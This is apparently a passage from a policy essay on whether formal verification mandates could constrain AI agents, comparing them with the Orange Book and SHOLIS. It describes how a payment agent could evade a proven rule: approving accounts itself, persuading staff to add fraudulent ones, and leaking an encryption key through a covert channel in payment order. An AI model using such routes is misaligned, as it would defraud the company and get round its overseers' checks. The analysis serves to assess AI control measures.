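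If the agent can add accounts to the approved list, it can approve an account and then pay it. Every payment still goes to an account on the list, so the theorem remains true, just as System Z satisfied Bell–LaPadula by relabelling every file. The company therefore also has to prove that only an authorised person can change the list. Even then, the agent might send a message that persuades an employee to add a fraudulent account, and the company would lose money without the software violating either property.

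Other actions that the list might include, such as sending confidential data outside the company, would be much harder to rule out. An agent that can pay 16 suppliers in any order has about 21 trillion orders to choose from, enough to encode 44 bits. In three rounds of payments, it could leak a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who could see the order. This is a covert channel, like the file lock. To exclude it, the company would need something like noninterference, which the xv6 proof does not include. The company could fix the order of payments, but the amounts and times might still carry information.

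An assessor would then have to check that the theorem expresses the rule, that the proof is about the software the company runs, and that the company has set up the approved list properly. A computer can do part of this. The assessor would also have to handle requests for exceptions, such as an urgent payment to a new supplier at night, when nobody can approve it. Each exception would need its own argument, as the print spooler did.

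Such a rule would still prevent a whole class of thefts, including ones no tester had imagined, at a cost that now looks manageable. But the agent could satisfy it while paying an approved supplier a hundred times over, so the rule's value would depend on how well the government chose the list.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A mandate is more promising now than in 1983 or 1991, for three reasons. A verified gatekeeper or kernel could serve many AI products, so developers could share the cost, whereas the SHOLIS proofs were useful only for landing helicopters. Companies that host their own models also run the software they would be verifying, so they have some of Amazon's reasons to verify it. And attackers have become more dangerous. ARIA points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. As AI makes such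 flaws easier to find, customers may be willing to pay more for software that provably lacks them.

Other differences make the task harder. Even SHOLIS, which had a single purpose, needed thousands of requirements. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks that its developers never considered, so nobody can write a comparable list. The Orange Book addressed the threat of hostile programs, but a person had to write each one in advance. A capable AI agent could look for gaps in its restrictions while running.

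AI deployment is also harder to control. The Ministry of Defence knew which ships carried SHOLIS, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without permission. A deployment rule would then restrain only people willing to obey it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling the hardware, which would require chipmakers and governments around the world to cooperate. Neither defence mandate needed such cooperation, because each applied only to what one country's government bought or evaluated.
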